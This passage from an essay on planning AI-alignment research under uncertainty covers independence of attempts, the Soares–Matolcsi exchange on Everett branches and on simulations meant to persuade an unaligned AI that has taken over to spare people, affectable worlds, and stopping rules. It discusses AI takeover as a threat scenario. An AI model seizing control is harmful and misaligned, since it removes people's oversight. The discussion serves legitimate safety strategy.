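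More teams would never raise the chance above 0.6, but a second learning rule could. If she also gives that rule a credence of 0.6, independent of L, and five teams use each rule, the chance of at least one success is about 0.82. This figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. Two rules that look different may depend on the same mathematics, just as the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses concerned different problems but were refuted in the same paper.

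Repeating an attempt can still be useful as a test. The first failure of a method can show that all later attempts would fail too, whereas a failed coin toss is no evidence about the next one. Developers who suspect that a single fact determines whether all the attempts succeed should therefore make the first one small enough that they could survive its failure, and look for a different method if it fails.

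All of this assumes that one success is enough. If one failure among ten powerful systems would be a disaster, the comparison reverses. The chance that all ten succeed is about 1 in 1,000 if the attempts are independent, but one half if a single fact decides them all.

### If nearly every branch goes the same way

Nate Soares drew on this difference between a fact and a chance when he distinguished a 20 percent credence in success from a belief that 20 percent of Everett branches succeed. The distinction matters for David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, which suggests that if humanity succeeds, its descendants should run simulations of worlds like ours and reward the AI systems in them that spare people. An AI that took over the real world might then spare people too, in case it was in a simulation. Soares objected that the successful branches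 might be too rare to provide enough resources for this. He calculated that at a share of 2<sup>−75</sup>, the survivors would struggle to secure even one star for people in the failed branches, even if they offered everything they had in exchange.

In a 2024 comment exchange, Matolcsi asked why Soares works on AI safety if the outcome is nearly fixed. Which child a couple conceives depends on tiny physical fluctuations, so some branches that split off before Soares's birth don't contain him. If almost no branches survive, with or without him, his life's work can hardly have changed the share that do. Someone who believed this might do better to buy bed nets against malaria, because the years of healthy life they save are fairly easy to calculate.

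Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on the argument by supposing that Soares's existence reduces the chance of an AI takeover by 1 in 10 billion. A single 50/50 event 35 years ago might have determined whether someone as useful was born, so such an event can change that chance by far more than 2<sup>−75</sup>. Only ten years ago, a little luck with the weather or an illness could have given Soares an extra week of work. Greenblatt estimated that even this would reduce the risk by about 1 in 10 trillion.

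Soares asked in reply whether Matolcsi would give up on a fully deterministic universe just because its fate was already determined. He argued that physics probably does fix the outcome, but that people still don't know how sensitive the public is to argument or how sensibly governments would respond. He expected the share to be extremely small only if humanity is in fact on course to fail, and only over a few years, since chance can replace much of the population over several decades. He had meant 2<sup>−75</sup> as the price of a star, not as an estimate of the chance of survival. Matolcsi said he already understood the difference between credence and physical probability, but still doubted that the physical probability could be so low.

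Soares is right that a fixed outcome can depend on effort. If a surgeon operates and the patient recovers in practically every branch, the recovery is overdetermined, but the patient would have died without the operation. Matolcsi's argument avoids this problem by comparing branches in which people do different amounts of work. It works well against someone who is certain that the surviving share is below 2<sup>−75</sup> however much work people do.

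The argument doesn't work against someone who thinks this is likely but not certain. Suppose a person has no idea how large the share is, so she gives 1 percent credence to each of the 100 powers of ten between 10<sup>−100</sup> and 1, spread evenly within each on a logarithmic scale. She is then about 77 percent sure that the share is below 2<sup>−75</sup>. But her credence in survival is her average for the share, which is about 0.43 percent, and nine tenths of that comes from the possibility that the share is above a tenth. Her reason to work on safety would come almost entirely from such possibilities, which makes her position weak, since she gave that one 1 percent out of ignorance.

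If a mathematical fact like L decides the outcome, luck can't change that outcome in any branch. But people can still find out what the fact is and choose a method that doesn't depend on it.

### Planning for the worlds where effort helps

Near the end of the exchange, Soares agreed that the worlds where survival depends on his choices are the ones that make those choices meaningful. Some people who plan AI safety work call these "affectable worlds". If alignment will happen anyway, extra work on it adds little, and if it is practically impossible, the work can't succeed. Someone who thinks one of these is probably true may still do best to plan for the worlds in between, because her work makes the most difference there.

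Suppose the researcher could spend 10 on collecting enough data to make D true. This would help only in the second of her four cases, where L is true but the data are insufficient, and to which she gives a credence of 0.3. With the new data, alignment would be easy exactly when L is true, so collecting the data and then proceeding is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 − 10 = 30. That is much better than waiting, so thinking about the case she can affect has led her to a good project.

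It would be a mistake for her to then treat L as certain. She would value the project at 90 and see no reason to check L, even though settling L before collecting the data would raise the project's value from 30 to 0.6 × 90 = 54. The cases where L is false looked hopeless only because better data can't help in them, but not proceeding would avoid a loss of 50 there.

How much she loses by planning for the wrong case depends on why it is wrong. If the data were already sufficient, she wastes 10 and still gets her 100. If L is false, the second case was impossible, and no amount of further data could have made the project succeed. She then loses the 10, another 50 by proceeding, and whatever she might have achieved by putting the same effort into another learning rule or into persuading developers to hold back.

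In 2022, Yudkowsky warned against planning as if a convenient world were the real one. He argued that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant possibility, they tell themselves that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Five independent assumptions, each with a probability of one half, have about a 3 percent chance of all being true. He thought people should keep working in the world as it appears to be, which would also leave them better placed to use any unexpected good luck.

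Mathematics makes this warning stronger, because assumptions that are each possible may be impossible together. A planner might make the convenient assumptions that she needs labels for only half of the possible inputs, that her learner will work without any assumptions about the world, and that its error rate will be reliably low. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out this combination, so its probability is 0, even if she gets a higher number by multiplying the probabilities of the separate assumptions.

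*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, grants for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and should do whatever most improves its odds, but objects that "dying with dignity", his name for the right attitude, is a demotivating way to think about the problem. In card games, an out is a card that could still win the game for a losing player, and playing to your outs means playing as if that card will come. This is good strategy as long as the card is in the deck. A card player can often work that out from the cards on the table, but the researcher can't tell by looking whether a world in which L is true is possible.

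She can at least decide in advance when to stop. Before she pays for the data, her project is worth more than waiting only if her credence in L is above 0.4. After she pays, she can't recover the 10, so the threshold falls to one third. She should stop at once if L is refuted, or if weaker evidence takes her credence below the threshold.

Very high stakes make such a limit harder to use. If success were worth a billion instead of 100, proceeding would look worthwhile at any credence above about 1 in 20 million, and nobody can judge whether a credence in L should be slightly above or below that. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay described a person who devotes her life to building a time machine because it would be very valuable, and who can't bring herself to give up as evidence against it accumulates. She would do better to write down at the start which results would make her stop and what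 more modest machine she would build instead.
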